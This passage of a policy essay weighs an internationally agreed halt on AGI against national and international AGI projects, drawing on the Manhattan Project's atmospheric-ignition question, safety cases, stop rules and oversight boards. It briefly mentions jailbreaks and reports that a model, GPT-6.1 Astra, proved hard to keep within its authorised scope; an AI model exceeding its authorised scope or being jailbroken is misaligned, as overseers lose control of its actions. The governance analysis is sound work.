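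The lack of outside review did no harm in 1945, because the physicists were right. It would matter more in an AGI project, where the evidence would be poorer. Saunders ranks kinds of evidence from mathematical proof down to "vibes". Nuclear physicists could have the second-best kind, a solid theory that allows precise estimates, but he thinks AI developers probably can't. At best, they could have a safety case, supported by tests, that the scientific community broadly accepts. He gives a much lower rank to the case where a system has behaved dangerously and its developers have patched it without understanding the cause.

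The Manhattan Project also continued after Germany dropped out of the race, and a project founded to beat China might be just as hard to stop. Forethought warns in its essay on a single Western project that centralising could make a pause politically harder at the crucial time, even with a larger lead, because the government would have justified the project as a way to win. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, calls such a race a "suicide race" that would leave no opportunity to solve alignment. His claim is plausible for a close race but overstated for a project with a long lead.

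Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, compare a halt with a US national project in more detail in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want governments first to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later to use it for a halt that might last decades. They rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as high under a national project and low under a halt. Their main reason is that people have to move slowly to notice and solve problems, so a racing project would solve "only the easiest problems".

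These ratings compare a halt that works with a project that races. A halt that several countries ignored would be more dangerous than Barnett and Scher suggest, and a project with a secure lead might be safer. But even a secure lead may not be enough if alignment is hard. Suppose a project is two years ahead of its nearest rival and alignment needs ten years of research. After waiting two years, the project has to go ahead despite the risk, let the rival pass, or persuade the rival to stop too. Persuading the rival would require the same international agreement that supporters of a halt wanted from the start.

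Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions that might justify a race to build superintelligence: that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that, under the same assumptions, the race would be extremely dangerous, partly because it would raise the risk of war between great powers. A state that expected to lose everything would have a strong reason to attack before its rival built superintelligence.

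For a halt to last, each country has to be able to check that the others have stopped. *The Manhattan Trap* is optimistic about this, arguing that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and stand apart from the rest of the economy. Hastings-Woodhouse is more doubtful. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a data centre shows no physical trace of which computations it has run. Chips with built-in controls might solve this, though they could take several years to develop and deploy. The AI industry in 2026 supports her doubts, because the models that bring companies closer to AGI are the same ones they sell.

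### When a project would amount to a halt

Suppose an AGI project adopts a stop rule that forbids it to train a more capable model until it has shown that the risk is below a set limit. If alignment is hard, nobody can honestly show this, so the project doesn't train the model. It keeps its staff and computers, but as long as it obeys the rule, it does what it would have done under a halt.

Hastings-Woodhouse comes close to this conclusion, although she takes no position on whether a centralised project is a good idea. She thinks the project should go ahead only with positive evidence of safety, and that it may become possible to train a very advanced model before anyone can produce a watertight safety case for it. She infers that "pauses are likely to be necessary", and that following her rules would in effect delay AGI until the science improves.

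The argument works only if the project recognises that alignment is hard. Bethe could answer Teller with a few days of calculation, but no single measurement will show how hard alignment is. Barnett and Scher suggest looking at easier versions of the problem, such as preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Developers who can't prevent jailbreaks will probably also fail at more complicated kinds of safety. OpenAI's difficulty in keeping GPT-6.1 Astra within its authorised scope is similar evidence. But nobody has said how much such evidence should convince a project that alignment is too hard.

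Repeated attempts to satisfy the rule could also make it less effective. Suppose alignment is hard, reviewers wrongly accept an unsound safety case 5 percent of the time, and the project submits a new version every three months. After ten years and 40 submissions, the chance that they have accepted at least one unsound case is 87 percent. The true figure might be lower, because reviewers who have found a flaw once would look for it again. But a project whose staff are paid to keep trying would still face this problem, which an agreement that nobody may apply for ten years would avoid.

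The rule may also allow a project to weigh the risk against the benefits. Saunders would prefer safety cases that keep the risk below an acceptable level whatever the benefits, but he fears that nobody will understand AI well enough to write them. He expects projects to compare risks with benefits instead, and suggests that the benefits might have to be ten times as large. A project following this rule would not necessarily stop because alignment was hard. If its leaders regarded a Chinese victory as a catastrophe, they could count avoiding it as a benefit large enough to justify almost any risk. Saunders himself is more afraid of both sides cutting corners than of China developing the technology.

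A project that stops under its own rule also leaves other developers free to continue, and it loses some of its lead each month it waits. Barnett and Scher see a possible way out in centralising American AI. There would be fewer developers to stop, and a project that found its own strategy too dangerous could switch to designing the technology for enforcing a halt. The obstacle, they say, is that the people in charge might have to give up their power.

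The ignition episode is much better evidence that insiders will look for a danger than that they will give up their goal if they find one. Teller's colleagues concluded that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, so the project could continue. If alignment is hard, an AGI project would find that its system was dangerous, or be unable to tell, and would have to stop in either case. The only comparable test at Los Alamos came when the scientists learned that Germany had no bomb, and nearly everyone kept working. To that extent the episode favours a halt, though it can't show that governments would agree to one or keep to it.

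### Rules for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposed seven safety features for an AGI project run by the US government. The most important is a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or forbid training a larger model and using it inside the project.

The project's technical teams would have to present a safety case to the board at several checkpoints. She suggests checkpoints before training begins, after the first stage of training, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and whenever the model is about to get more access to computers or data. The board would set the acceptable level of risk, and work could continue only if a supermajority voted for it. A doubtful minority could therefore stop the project. On the Apollo quarantine committee, by contrast, NASA could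 veto any interference.

A risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of each kind of catastrophe at every checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to keep this team separate from the people who manage the risks, because deciding how much risk to accept is a value judgement and can distort an estimate. Internal auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods. They could also hear technical objections from staff, who could stay anonymous by having someone else present their case.

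Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once. That person might have to justify the decision to the auditors and risk monitors within the hour, and a credible alarm would reach the board and a senior official a few hours later. The board would make the final decision on whether to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this with Toyota's factories, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it.

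The government would also have a plan ready in case the board found a danger that the project could not fix quickly. It would tell China that it had paused, share evidence of the dangerous abilities, if possible in a form China could verify, and begin negotiating a treaty. A team outside the core project, probably at a national laboratory, would work from the start of the project on ways to check that countries were complying with such a treaty.

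### Would any of this have mattered at Los Alamos?

The air could not ignite whichever of these rules the physicists followed, but some of the rules might have changed how well they could justify their confidence before the test.

| Feature | Likely effect on the ignition question |
|---|---|
| Board with binding authority | It would probably have approved Trinity, but only after seeing a written argument |
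| Separate risk monitors | They might have asked for a probability, or for a measurement of nitrogen fusion |
| Internal auditors | They might have looked for mistakes that the theorists shared |
| Channel for dissent | Little, because Oppenheimer already listened to Teller |
| Emergency stop | None, because nobody can interrupt a nuclear explosion |
| Separate intelligence office | Little, because the physicists thought they had ruled out ignition |

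The board and the risk monitors would probably have made the most difference. To satisfy them, Konopinski would have had to write something like LA-602 before July 1945 instead of afterwards. Risk monitors who started work in 1943 could also have asked for the nitrogen measurement early enough for it to matter.

The channel for dissent would have mattered more for the decision to use the bomb. Saunders notes that Szilard's petition never reached Truman, and that Groves responded by looking for evidence that Szilard had broken the law. A scientist who had doubts about ignition in the last weeks would have had good reason to keep quiet.

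Hastings-Woodhouse uses the ignition episode to argue for a separate office to track China's progress, so that the people building AGI could not exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. She suggests that overestimating its rivals made the Manhattan Project more willing to take risks, including a small risk of igniting the atmosphere. The example is weak, because no known document shows that concern about Germany led anyone to accept a remaining risk of ignition.

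A better example is that the project continued after the investigators found that Germany had no bomb. The project had good intelligence by then, but no rule that required anyone to act on it. Saunders proposes such a rule, under which anyone in a race would write down in advance the conditions for leaving it, including a lead so large that there is no need to hurry. With written conditions as well as good intelligence, the project would at least have had to decide in late 1944 whether to go on.

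### Would a project keep the rules?

Forethought's essay on a single Western project asks what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it had huge power. Rival companies have commercial reasons to expose one another's failings, but a single project's checks would depend on government policy, which is easier to reverse. The authors tentatively conclude that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, though they stress that they are very uncertain.

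Hastings-Woodhouse's board has this weakness. Congress could amend the law that created it. She suggests choosing its members much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's are chosen. The president appoints those commissioners, so a president who wanted AGI quickly could choose board members who agreed. Qualified members might also be hard to find, because the project could already employ many of the people who understand the dangers best.

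She wants the board to judge whether a model is technically safe and leave strategy to others, but admits that no clear line separates the two and that fear of falling behind could affect how much risk the board accepts. One of the crises she says the government should plan for is the discovery that China has AGI or is about to have it. She doesn't say whether the board's limit would still apply then, when the pressure to abandon it would be greatest.

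The rules could still help if they made it harder to avoid asking for approval. Compton did not ask the university's president about the Chicago reactor because he expected a refusal. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, the head of an AGI project would have to ask the board. A leader who wanted to go ahead anyway would have to defy the law or get it changed, with written objections on record.

### An international project

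Some of the pressure on a national project comes from other countries, and including them in the project might relieve it. Niels Bohr proposed making the Soviet Union a partner in developing the atomic bomb. Ord reports that Roosevelt saw the plan's potential but that Churchill dismissed it because he distrusted the Soviets.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively sets out a modern version in unusual detail. Nine democracies would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban anyone else on their territory from training frontier models. The hope is that a monopoly would give them room to slow down, since even pauses of a few months could be very valuable.

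This would remove some rivals and let more governments see what the project was doing. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches to shut the data centres down. The switches are mainly meant to prevent the United States from seizing control, but a government that feared a dangerous model could presumably use them too.

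Whether the members could stop the project by voting depends on whether the vote is to stop or to continue. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so it could block a decision to stop on its own, while any four of the nine founders could block a decision to continue. Forethought's examples of major decisions include releasing a model and setting its alignment targets, but not starting a training run. If training counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could continue with only its own votes.

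The project's purpose would still be to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, to stay far ahead. The draft treaty defines a safe model as one that has passed extensive tests intended to "minimise" the risk of losing control, but sets no limit on that risk. If alignment is hard, the lowest achievable risk may still be far too high.

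Secrecy would continue too, partly for good reasons. A rival who stole the models could build more advanced ones carelessly, so Forethought wants very strong security. Scientists outside the project would have to trust those inside, as they did with LA-602, although the insiders would come from more countries. The member governments would also earn a return on their shares in the project, so they would not be impartial judges of its safety.

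Countries left out might not accept the arrangement. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed after disputes with the Soviet Union over inspections and over when the Americans would give up their own bombs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals are unlikely to see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's advantage. Rivals could make the same objection to a project in which the United States holds 52 percent of the votes.

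The monopoly might not last either. Forethought's model is Intelsat, the international organisation that ran communications satellites. Intelsat was competing with national systems by the 1970s and regional ones by the 1980s, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*.

But an international project could amount to almost a halt if it also adopted a stop rule. Its members, and any outside countries that wanted a share of the benefits, would have agreed not to train frontier models of their own. If the project then failed to show that its next model was safe, none of these countries could go further. Forethought would encourage China to join, but doesn't expect the United States to accept China as a founder. If China stayed out and kept building, the members would face the same choice as a national project whose lead was running out.
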